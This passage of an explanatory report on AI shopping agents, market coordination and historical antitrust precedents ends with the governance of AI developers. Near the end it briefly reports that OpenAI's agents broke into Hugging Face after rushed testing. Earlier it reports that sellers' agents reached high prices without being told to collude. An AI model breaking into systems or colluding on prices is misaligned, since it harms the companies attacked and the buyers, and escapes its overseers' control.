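Agents could also make it practical to coordinate people without prices. In one method of matching workers to jobs, called deferred acceptance, each worker applies to their favourite employer. Employers provisionally keep the best applicants they have room for and reject the rest, who then apply to their next choice. When no rejected worker has anywhere left to apply, no worker and employer would both prefer to switch to each other. Everyone has to rank a great many options, which people find exhausting but an agent could do from a short description of their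 preferences.

AI can also create a need for new prices by making communication easier. When AI makes it easy to write job applications, employers get too many to read. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for actions that used to be free. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets sites charge AI crawlers for access.

The internet is also a precedent for caution. It mostly didn't lead shops to charge nearly the same price for the same thing, although many economists expected it to because it had made comparing prices so easy.

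### Preferences nobody stated

An agent can't ask its user about everything. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a home seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a home buyer may care about dozens of things, including some they have never put into words. The agent has to make assumptions about the preferences it hasn't been told, and these assumptions can affect prices.

Suppose two pairs of headphones differ only in battery life, and the longer-lasting pair costs $15 more. The value buyers place on the extra hours is spread evenly from $0 to $30, so half would choose the longer-lasting pair. Now suppose that 40 percent of buyers leave the choice to one developer's agent without mentioning battery life, and that the agent uses a value of $20 for the extra hours. All of those purchases go to the longer-lasting pair, and its share of sales rises from 50 to 70 percent. If the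 agent had used a value of $10, the share would have fallen to 30 percent.

The seller could also charge more. If the longer-lasting pair cost $19 more, only 37 percent of buyers would choose it for themselves, but the agent's $20 assumption would still give it 62 percent of sales. Manufacturers might then conclude that most people want longer battery life and design their next products to provide it. If the developer trained its next agent on these purchases, that agent would learn the old assumption as though it were what users wanted.

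People rely on defaults without AI too, such as buying the same brand as last time. But those habits differ from person to person, while a developer can give millions of people the same default at once. An agent could reduce the problem by asking the user a question when the answer would change its choice, or by learning from which purchases the user returns. Shahidi and colleagues say that knowing when to consult the user is one of the main challenges in designing agents.

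### When agents make the same mistake

Hadfield and Koh's condition that agents' errors should be independent matters more than it may seem. Suppose each agent estimates how much its user would pay for noise cancelling, and is typically wrong by about $10. Let *s* be that standard deviation, *N* the number of agents, and *r* the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if every agent is wrong by the same amount. If the errors average out to zero over many such questions, the variance of the agents' average estimate is

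*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *N*)

and its square root is the typical error of the average.

| Number of agents | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $3.16 | $3.30 | $6.08 |
| 1,000 | $0.32 | $1.05 | $5.48 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.01 | $1.00 | $5.48 |

Adding more agents removes only the part of the error that they don't share. With 1,000 agents, even a correlation of 0.01 between their errors more than triples the error of the average. Suppose noise cancelling costs $27 to add and is worth $30 to the average user. If the errors were independent, a manufacturer that relied on the agents' average would almost certainly add it. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3 and followed a bell curve, the average would fall below $27 about 29 percent of the time, and the manufacturer would leave out a feature that was worth its cost.

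Competition between developers helps if their models make different mistakes. If only agents from the same developer share errors, the shared part of the variance is multiplied by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, written as a fraction. The index for AI assistants was about 0.31 in May 2026, which would reduce the typical error with 1,000 agents from $5.48 to about $3.06. But if half of the shared variance were common to every developer's models, the error would fall only to about $4.44.

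There is little evidence on how much different models' errors overlap. Hadfield and Koh argue that copies of one agent will tend to make the same mistakes, and they cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. They don't estimate a correlation for language models, and the 0.3 used here is only an illustration. In the ACES mock shop, the three developers' models reacted alike to tags but favoured different parts of the page, so they seem to share some biases but not others.

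Those experiments measured the models' average preferences, not how far their choices missed what a particular user wanted. A better test would have many people choose products for themselves, have agents from several developers choose for the same people, and check how often the agents made the same mistakes. It should also check how often the people's friends made the same mistakes as one another when choosing for them, since advertising and fashion can mislead many people at once.

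### How close AI developers are to running an economy

AI developers are nowhere near coordinating an economy, although Sam Altman said in 2025 that the AI industry was "building a brain for the world". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig print his remark directly below Hayek's claim that no single mind could ever have all the facts. Lange's planning board would have set the price of every production good and decided how much the country invested, whereas AI developers set the price of their own models and influence which products some people buy. AI agents still complete very few purchases. Other companies decide what to make, what to charge and which factories to build, and they lose their own money if they are wrong.

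Developers could gain much more influence without anyone deciding to replace markets if people delegated most of their shopping to AI and sellers used the same few models to set prices and plan production. Goods would still have prices, and factories would still have private owners. But Mises valued market prices because they combine the separate judgements of everyone who trades, and a price would reflect those judgements much less if one company's model had supplied both the buyer's valuation and the seller's offer.

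## What do earlier concentrations of power show?

A company can have great power over trade without planning an economy. In the 1880s a railroad could ruin a town's merchants by charging them more than it charged their rivals further up the line. Since then a telegraph company, a telephone monopoly, airlines, banks and Google have each controlled something that others needed to do business. American or British authorities acted against all of them, sometimes within two years and sometimes after most of a century.

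### Railroads and the Interstate Commerce Act

Many American towns in the 1870s had only one railroad, while larger ones had several that competed for freight, and rates were lower where railroads competed. The Wabash railroad charged 15 cents per 100 pounds to carry goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York and 25 cents from Gilman, although Gilman was 86 miles closer. Illinois tried to stop this practice, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that a state couldn't regulate rates for journeys that crossed its borders, which left regulation of those rates to Congress.

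Large shippers also got secret discounts. In 1885 one Ohio railroad agreed to charge Standard Oil 10 cents a barrel and a small rival 35 cents, and to give Standard the extra 25 cents from each of the rival's barrels.

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railroads to publish their rates and keep them "reasonable and just". It banned secret discounts and, in similar circumstances, charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these rules, but the courts soon weakened the Commission. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that it could condemn a rate but couldn't set a new one. By 1905 the railroads had won, at least in part, 15 of the 16 Commission cases that reached the Court. In 1906, 19 years after the original act, Congress gave the Commission power to set maximum rates.

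Meanwhile, the industry had become more concentrated. Railroads with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt after the financial panic of 1893, and by 1906 seven groups controlled roughly two-thirds of all the track. This is the precedent for Wheeler's warning about an AI bust.

Antitrust law did better where one group controlled a single bottleneck. Several railroads jointly owned the terminals through which trains entered St. Louis, and in 1912 the Supreme Court made them admit other lines on fair terms. Lawyers call such a bottleneck an essential facility, meaning something that competitors need and can't reasonably duplicate. *In Re Air Passenger Comp. Res. Sys. Antitrust Lit* (1988), a ruling on airline computer reservation systems by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, discusses the St. Louis case as an example.

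### Western Union and the Associated Press

Western Union bought its last two large rivals in 1866 and then carried about nine in ten American telegrams. The Associated Press (AP) was an alliance of newspapers that shared the cost of gathering news by telegraph. Western Union gave AP's papers low rates, and in return they agreed not to use or support competing telegraph lines. A new telegraph company therefore couldn't win the biggest press customer. An existing AP member could usually keep a local competitor from joining, and a newspaper outside AP had to pay full price to collect its own news.

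The arrangement also had political uses. AP's western manager, William Henry Smith, was a close ally of Rutherford Hayes and helped his 1876 presidential campaign. The evidence is weaker for the more serious charge that Western Union let the Hayes campaign read Democrats' telegrams.

Congress considered dozens of bills to create a public telegraph or a subsidised rival, but none ended Western Union's dominance. By the time Congress put telegraph companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1910, the telephone was already taking away their business. AP resisted regulation for longer. When the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 1900 that it had to serve all newspapers on equal terms, AP closed its Illinois corporation and reorganised in New York.

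In 1945 the US Supreme Court struck down the Associated Press's membership rules. By then AP had more than 1,200 member papers, and a new morning paper in New York would have had to pay about $1.4 million to join if its competitors objected. The Court ruled against AP even though rival news agencies existed, because the members had combined to deny competitors something valuable. The same reasoning could apply to AI. If a leading developer signed exclusive licences with most large publishers, the deals wouldn't necessarily be lawful just because other developers existed.

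### AT&T's two decrees

By 1950 AT&T controlled 98 percent of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones. It bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric, which left other manufacturers with few customers. The government sued in 1949 to separate the two companies. In the 1956 settlement, or consent decree, AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of unregulated industries and to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost any American company.

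*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer, 2020) compares how often other companies' later patents cited AT&T's patents with how often they cited similar patents that the decree didn't cover. Citations to AT&T's patents rose by about 17 percent, and young and small companies were responsible for much of the increase. The gain came entirely from outside telecommunications. Within the telephone industry, free access to the patents made no measurable difference, apparently because AT&T still bought its equipment from itself, which left other manufacturers with few customers.

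Open-weight AI models might have the same limitation, since a free model doesn't bring a startup any users.

The government sued AT&T again in 1974. By then the company MCI wanted to sell long-distance calls, but it needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers. Building its own would have meant laying millions of miles of cable to homes and businesses, as the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California noted in summarizing MCI's own lawsuit. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies at the start of 1984. They became seven independent companies that had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms.

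AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to under half in 1996. Prices also fell sharply, though partly because regulators cut the fees carriers paid for local connections. The break-up succeeded in long distance because it removed the local companies' reason to favour AT&T. It did much less for local calls, where most customers still had one supplier. By the end of 2006, mergers had put four of the seven regional companies and AT&T back under one owner.

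### How airlines biased a travel agent's screen

In the mid-1970s American Airlines and United began putting computer terminals in travel agents' offices, and other airlines followed. Each system listed competitors' flights as well as its owner's, because agents would have had little use for it otherwise. According to the Seventh Circuit's decision in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), American's system, Sabre, served agencies that did 43 percent of the business, and United's, Apollo, served agencies that did 27 percent. Airlines sold 57 percent of their tickets, by revenue, through such systems.

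The court gives an invented example of the bias. A customer in Denver asks for a flight to New York at around noon. Frontier has one at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. The travel agent types the request into United's system, which ranks flights by how close they are to the requested time but adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights. Frontier's flight counts as 30 minutes away and United's as 25, so United's is listed first. The screen shows the true departure times, so an alert agent will see that Frontier's flight is closer to noon. But many customers don't mind a 25-minute difference, and the agent books the first flight listed.

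The screen also showed only eight flights, so a few penalties could push a convenient flight onto the next screen, which the agent saw only by pressing a button. The court thought the advantage would seem small, but it apparently brought the owners millions of dollars.

It is hard to say how many millions airlines earned from the extra ticket sales their reservation systems brought them. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the auditors who work for the US Congress, compared the estimates. A 1983 analysis for United found that a travel agency using United's Apollo system gave the airline 13 percent more revenue than it would have with another airline's system. United argued that only about half of this was new business, and put its total profit from such sales at a little over $40 million between 1978 and 1984. Consultants for 11 competing airlines put the profit at more than $500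 million for each of the two largest systems, over a period that ran to 1990. They assumed that 40 percent of the extra revenue was profit, while United assumed 10 percent. The auditors agreed that the extra sales should count, but found that the consultants had counted some of them twice and that the amount couldn't be determined from the data.

The Seventh Circuit asked why competition hadn't solved the problem of bias. An airline that suffered from it could have supported a neutral system, and one existed, but just 2 percent of agencies used it. Most agencies used only one system, so each large system controlled airlines' access to its agencies. An airline that left Sabre lost access to the agencies that used it.

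Contracts made it harder for agencies to leave. American's typically ran for five years, and the term could restart whenever American replaced a piece of equipment. An agency that left early owed damages that included $1.75 for each of 200 bookings per terminal for every month left on the contract. For an agency with five terminals and three years left, that charge came to as much as $63,000.

### What the display rules changed

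Congress asked for an investigation in 1982, and in 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, issued rules. A system's main display could no longer rank flights by airline. Owners had to charge all airlines the same fee for the same service and offer them the booking data the systems collected.

The Board didn't limit the fee itself. Before the rules, airlines had paid between 25 cents and $3 a booking, depending on what each had negotiated. American now charged everybody $1.75 and United $1.85. An airline that had paid $3 saved money, but one that had paid 25 cents now paid seven times as much. Republic Airlines challenged the equal-fee rule in court because it had raised Republic's costs. The owners could no longer profit as much from bias, but they still had market power because they controlled access to the agencies.

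They also found new ways to favour their own flights, according to the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997). The Board's rules covered only the main display, so some owners added biased secondary ones. Others chose criteria that sounded neutral but suited their own routes. Apollo gave heavy weight to how close a flight's departure was to the time the customer had requested. This often placed connecting journeys above more convenient flights that stopped on the way but needed no change of planes. United, a co-owner of Apollo, sold many connecting journeys through its hubs, while Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express, which complained, didn't run such hubs.

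Apollo also ranked connections higher when both flights carried the same airline's code. At Denver this helped a commuter airline that flew propeller planes under United's code and hurt Frontier, which flew jets on the same routes. Favoring these connections was partly justified, because passengers generally prefer to stay with one airline. But it was hard to decide how much weight that preference deserved, and the Department of Transportation had earlier declined to prescribe a ranking because it doubted there was a single best one. The department banned biased secondary displays in 1992 and restricted the other two practices from 1998, 14 years after the original rules.

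Regulators who try to keep an AI agent's recommendations neutral would face the same problem. They could easily ban a preference for the developer's own products. But a developer that knows which shops deliver fastest, for example, could still help or hurt those shops by choosing how much weight to give to fast delivery.

The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) repealed most of the rules on 31 January 2004 and the ban on display bias on 31 July. US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, so no system still had an owner whose flights it could favour. Airlines were also selling more tickets on their own websites, and they used their cheapest online fares to bargain for lower booking fees. The Department accepted that each system still had power over most airlines, and thought that systems might sell bias to the highest bidder. A travel-industry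 consultant quoted by FlightGlobal also predicted this, calling it "pay for position".

The rules ended open favouritism but didn't make the market competitive. Changes in ownership and the arrival of the internet did more for competition, though the rules protected smaller airlines during the 20 years this took.

### How a few banks could move LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a daily estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from each other. Lenders used it as a reference price. A company might pay interest of LIBOR plus 2 percent on a loan, so its payments rose and fell with the rate. By 2012, contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on LIBOR.

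Each morning, each bank on a panel reported the interest rate at which it thought it could borrow. The US dollar panel had 16 banks for several years. The organisers discarded the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight. A bank didn't need to have borrowed anything at the rate it reported.

Suppose the 16 honest answers run from 2.90 to 3.05 percent in steps of 0.01. The middle eight run from 2.94 to 3.01, and their average is 2.975. Suppose the bank that would have said 3.01 says 2.85 instead. The organisers discard its answer as one of the four lowest, but 2.93 then replaces 3.01 in the middle group, and the average falls.

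| | Answers averaged | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank is honest | 2.94 to 3.01 | 2.975% |
| The bank at 3.01 gives a very low answer | 2.93 to 3.00 | 2.965% |
| The banks at 2.99, 3.00 and 3.01 all do so | 2.91 to 2.98 | 2.945% |

Discarding extreme answers limited the damage, since an answer of 1.00 percent would have had the same effect as 2.85. But banks could still manipulate the rate, and a tiny change was worth a lot of money. A bank that owed three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion would save $250,000 from the single false answer, and $750,000 if two other banks did the same.

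Traders whose profits depended on LIBOR asked colleagues who submitted the rates to raise or lower them. Britain's Financial Services Authority found 257 such requests at Barclays alone, starting in 2005. During the financial crisis, Barclays also reported rates that were too low because high rates would have made it look weak. Whoever was on the other side of the traders' bets lost money. Lenders lost when the rate was too low and borrowers lost when it was too high, so nobody has produced a reliable total for the harm.

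Journalists raised doubts about LIBOR in the spring of 2008. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay American and British authorities about $450 million, and fines for all the banks eventually totaled about $9 billion. Britain made the setting of LIBOR a regulated activity in 2013. Criminal cases against individuals were less successful. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known trader, because the judge had misdirected the jury.

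Even with better supervision, banks no longer lent to each other enough to show the true rate, so regulators replaced LIBOR with rates based on actual loans. In the United States, the new rate draws on about a trillion dollars or more of overnight lending a day, so false answers from a few people can't move it. The last panel of banks stopped reporting dollar rates in June 2023, 18 years after the earliest requests found at Barclays.

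AI could produce reference prices in much the same way if many buyers and sellers asked the same few models what a used bicycle or an hour of design work was worth. A developer could base its model's estimates on recent sales, as regulators did with lending, but that would work only while enough people still agreed prices using their own judgement rather than the model's earlier estimates.

### Google Search

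In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and in the text adverts that appear beside the results. Google handled nearly 90 percent of US searches in 2020. In 2021 it paid Apple, phone makers and browser companies more than $26 billion to make it the default search engine. People could switch, but most didn't, so competing search engines got too few users to improve their results. Advertisers paid more than they would have in a competitive market.

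Google answers that it won by being better. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026), writing for Google, points out that Apple and Mozilla testified that they chose its search engine for its quality. That may well be true, and if so, Google could have won many defaults without demanding exclusivity.

In September 2025, Mehta rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also refused to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine or to make it show users a menu of search engines. But he did ban exclusive contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued the final judgment that December in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025). Google must share some of its search index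 and user data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results and adverts. A technical committee will help enforce these requirements. The order lasts six years, according to Badini's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*.

The judgment also covers AI, because the court didn't want Google to extend its dominance in search to chatbots. It applies to AI products that have answering questions on a wide range of topics as a principal function. The judge named OpenAI among the companies that would easily qualify for help. The definition leaves out AI that only sorts photos or drafts emails. It might also leave out an agent that only placed orders, though most shopping agents are part of a general assistant.

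Mehta rejected the payment ban because he expected it to harm others, such as the browser companies that depend on Google's payments. State governments object that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) makes a similar complaint. The objection has force because a rival with few users can seldom outbid a company that earns far more from each default. But a ban would have let Google keep the billions it now pays out, and Apple might still have made Google the default without being paid.

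Both sides have appealed. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in October, argues that the judge put other considerations ahead of restoring competition. Google and the Department have asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They also disagree in the lower court about what the order requires.

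American courts have become reluctant to break up technology companies. In September 2026 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to make Google sell parts of its advertising business, although she had found an illegal monopoly there too. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, criticizes both judges for leaving Google with the means it had used to break the law. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, federal enforcers have now lost all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies.

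### The cases side by side

| Case | What it controlled | Who lost | Remedy | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Routes to market | Small towns and shippers | Public, reasonable rates | 19 years from the act to power over rates | Less discrimination, but later protection for incumbents |
| Western Union and AP | Telegraph lines and news | Excluded newspapers, rival telegraphs | Open AP membership | Nearly 80 years | AP opened up; the telephone weakened Western Union |
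| AT&T, 1956 | Patents and equipment sales | Equipment makers | Free patent licences | 7 years from lawsuit | More innovation, but not in telephones |
| AT&T, 1982 | Local connections | Long-distance rivals and callers | Break-up | 10 years from lawsuit | Competition in long distance |
| Airline systems | Order of flights | Rival airlines, passengers | Neutral displays, equal fees | 2 years from investigation | Open bias ended; subtler bias continued |
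| LIBOR | A reference price | Parties to contracts, in both directions | Fines, then new rates | 18 years from first known requests | Replaced |
| Google Search | Default placement | Rivals and advertisers | Data sharing, no exclusive deals | 5 years from lawsuit | Under appeal |

Rules about conduct needed repeated fixes where the company still had a reason to misbehave. The more lasting successes removed that reason. AT&T no longer owned the local telephone companies, airlines no longer owned the reservation systems, and the new interest rates did not depend on any bank's opinion. Seven remedies are too few to prove a general rule, and these cases are famous partly because the problem was serious. New technology also caused some of the improvement that might otherwise be credited to regulators.

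### When regulation protects incumbents

Critics of regulation argue that the railroad commission ended up serving the railroads, which economists call regulatory capture. The historian Gabriel Kolko, in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), argued that many railroad managers had wanted federal regulation early on, because price wars kept breaking up their private agreements. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Commission. He wrote that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Railroads also backed a 1903 law against secret discounts, which had been costing them money.

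The clearest evidence comes from trucking, which began to take freight from the railroads in the 1920s. In 1935 Congress put interstate trucking under the same Commission, so new trucking companies needed its permission to enter, and existing ones could object. Companies bought and sold these permits for large sums, which nobody would have paid if entry had been easy. The permits lost most of their value when Congress opened up the industry in 1980. The economist George Stigler used trucking as an example in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit.

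The airline regulator had a similar record. Between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled airlines, and approved none. The same agency later wrote the display rules to help smaller airlines. By then Congress had taken away its control over routes and fares and was about to close it down, so it had few incumbents left to protect.

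Capture doesn't explain everything the railroad commission did. In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), the historian Albro Martin argued that the commission deprived railroads of investment by repeatedly refusing the rate increases they asked for after 1906. Farmers and small-town merchants had also demanded the 1887 act, and they gained from it. The commission seems to have served different groups at different times, and it was most harmful when it controlled who could enter the market.

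A licence to train frontier models would carry that risk. Established developers could handle the paperwork, and their experts would probably help write the requirements. A rule against hidden bias in rankings carries less risk, because a newcomer doesn't need permission to start. Even so, rules about conduct can outlive their purpose. The Department of Transportation gave its airline rules an expiry date, so it had to decide every few years whether to keep them. The Interstate Commerce Commission had no such date and lasted until the end of 1995.

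Some economists, including Boudreaux (1992) in *Beneficent Bias*, opposed even the display rules. The test the Justice Department proposed in the 2004 review is a reasonable compromise. It would allow regulation only where market power is substantial and lasting, and where the rules would work without large costs of their own.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI is cheaper and less settled than most of these industries were. Prices per token have fallen quickly, and the ranking of the leading developers changes. However, American railroads' average charge for moving a ton one mile also fell, from about 1.9 cents in 1870 to 0.7 cents in 1900. Farmers were angry because shippers in Gilman paid more than shippers in Peoria, and the falling average didn't remove that difference. Similarly, cheaper tokens wouldn't help a shop that an agent unfairly left out.

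Turnover among leaders is better evidence against lasting power, but it can stop. Google overtook AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos, as Vaheesan recalls, and then led search for two decades. Brookings argues that the big platforms used open access to the internet to grow, then denied it to others once they were dominant. But chatbots have given Google serious competition without an order from the court. AI developers may one day face a similar rival, although Google is now a leading AI developer itself.

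Courts and regulators also act slowly compared with how quickly AI models change. The government sued Google two years before ChatGPT existed, and the resulting order will outlast many generations of models. The airline regulators took 14 years to deal with criteria that changed far less often than AI models do.

AI is also general-purpose. The Civil Aeronautics Board knew airlines well and had to regulate only one kind of screen. The same AI model may choose headphones for a shopper, set a shop's prices and answer questions about an election, and no existing regulator covers all three. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that comparing AI with older technologies is itself the problem. Lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure because they already have laws for those. Each comparison is partly right but incomplete. Product-safety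 law, for example, deals more with how a company uses a system than with who controls the underlying model.

They go further and argue that some AI systems now exercise power directly, by making decisions and coordinating people's behaviour, rather than serving only as tools of existing institutions. Electricity and the printing press, by contrast, made their owners more powerful. They propose treating these AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This claim is about what the systems do, and it doesn't require them to be conscious or to have rights.

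The airline case supports part of this argument. A reservation system produced a list, and a person chose from it and could press a button to see more. An AI agent can make the choice and complete the purchase, so the buyer may never see the other options. The earlier biases were also deliberate. Somebody at an airline decided on each penalty, and LIBOR investigators could read the traders' messages. The sellers' agents that reached high prices without instructions to collude left no such evidence because nobody had planned the high prices, so a law that required proof of intent would not cover them.

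The argument is less helpful in deciding whom to hold responsible. All the remedies in the table applied to companies or the people who worked for them, since a reservation system can't pay a fine or open its records to a court, and neither can an AI model. Calling the model an actor could give its developer an excuse, whereas a developer that has to answer for unplanned effects has a reason to look for them before releasing the model.

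## To whom do AI developers answer now?

Customers can leave an AI developer, investors can sell its shares, directors can dismiss its chief executive, and staff can resign. Courts can award damages, and governments can change the law. Bovens's definition of accountability requires that a group get information about the developer's conduct, be able to judge that conduct, and be able to impose a consequence. Most of these groups lack at least one of the three.

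### Customers and investors

Customers can punish a company quickly, as Americans did when they uninstalled ChatGPT in March 2026. But they often lack information. A shopper, for example, can't see which shops an AI agent left out.

Investors get more information, especially once a company lists its shares. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale to other technology companies. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, but their shares carry no vote on ordinary matters.

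Suppliers might have more influence through their contracts. Several of the companies that provide Anthropic with chips and computing power also offer it financing, with conditions on when it can draw the money. Zinner cautions that this doesn't show that any supplier has used those conditions to pressure Anthropic. The company owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year to September 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering. After the offering, it has enough to cover more than three such years. It can probably do without any one lender, but doing without chips would be harder.

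### Who can remove the leaders?

A board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so power over a company's leaders depends on who chooses its directors.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of the seven; shareholders choose three, with 50.1 percent of the votes held by the founders |
| Google | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet; in 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half of the votes |
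| xAI | Shareholders of SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026; special shares give Elon Musk significant voting power |

Page and Brin could replace Alphabet's board if they agreed, and other shareholders couldn't do it without at least one of them. Musk runs SpaceX and holds its special shares, so he helps choose the people who would have to dismiss him. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, where he has about 60 percent of the votes, according to Webull.

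OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose and the people its conduct affects, as well as shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them at any time. At first, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. Delaware's attorney general gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who weren't on the company's board. Because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, these two elected officials have some say over OpenAI's structure that they don't have over Google's.

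In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they gave staff and investors very little explanation, and they couldn't run the company without the support of both groups.

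### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Shareholders elect the other directors, but a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the shareholders' votes. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute that share, so the public can't win a vote that the founders oppose.

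Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, the founders' ordinary shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. The founders could give away nearly all of these shares and still keep their majority.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the special share's votes split in the same proportion as the public's. A proposal that won 60 percent of the ordinary votes would then pass with 60 percent of the total. The special share lapses if the group stays below three founders for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

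On paper, the four directors chosen by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei without the founders' consent. But the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in October that one of the four seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties.

It is also unclear whom the trust answers to. Its trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as opaque. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points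 out that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management. They could replace directors who tolerated biased recommendations, but they couldn't order anyone to correct those recommendations.

Guardians who pick their own successors can also fail at the job. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. The researchers warn that such guardians may hurt investors and still achieve the opposite of what they intended.

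### What the stock-market listing changed

The trust kept its four seats after the listing, but outside investors lost one. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares elected a director of their own. Shareholders now elect that director in a general vote, in which the founders have a majority.

In return, investors and the public get regular financial reports, and Anthropic can face lawsuits if it misleads shareholders. The listing also makes it much easier to sue over the company's public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation must own 2 percent of its shares to bring such a case, but $2 million of shares is enough if the company is listed. At the offer price, 2 percent of Anthropic would have cost about $28 billion.

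This is a real but narrow gain in accountability. Delaware courts rarely overturn a decision if the directors were well informed and had no conflict of interest. The directors must consider everyone whom Anthropic's conduct materially affects, but a shop that Claude left out could enforce that duty only by buying $2 million of Anthropic's stock, alone or with others.

### What staff and courts can do

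Staff often know about a problem first. According to a New York Times investigation described in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI employees warned managers that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. They were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

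The events of 2023 show that employees can overpower a board when nearly all of them act together. Those employees brought back a chief executive at a time when many of them hoped to sell shares in the company. Staff may be less united over a safety test or a biased ranking, and few will threaten to resign over a product's ranking.

Courts can force a company to reveal what it would rather keep private. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its founding mission. A jury ruled against him in May 2026, but Fortune reports that former directors testified publicly at the trial that Altman had misled them. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths they believe ChatGPT contributed to, and an advocacy group has sued it under California's anti-hacking law over the Hugging Face intrusion.

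A court can act only if somebody with a legal claim brings a case. If an AI agent breaks into someone's computer system, the owner has a fairly clear claim. A shop that loses sales because an agent ranked it badly may have no claim, and would struggle to find out what happened.

### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control:

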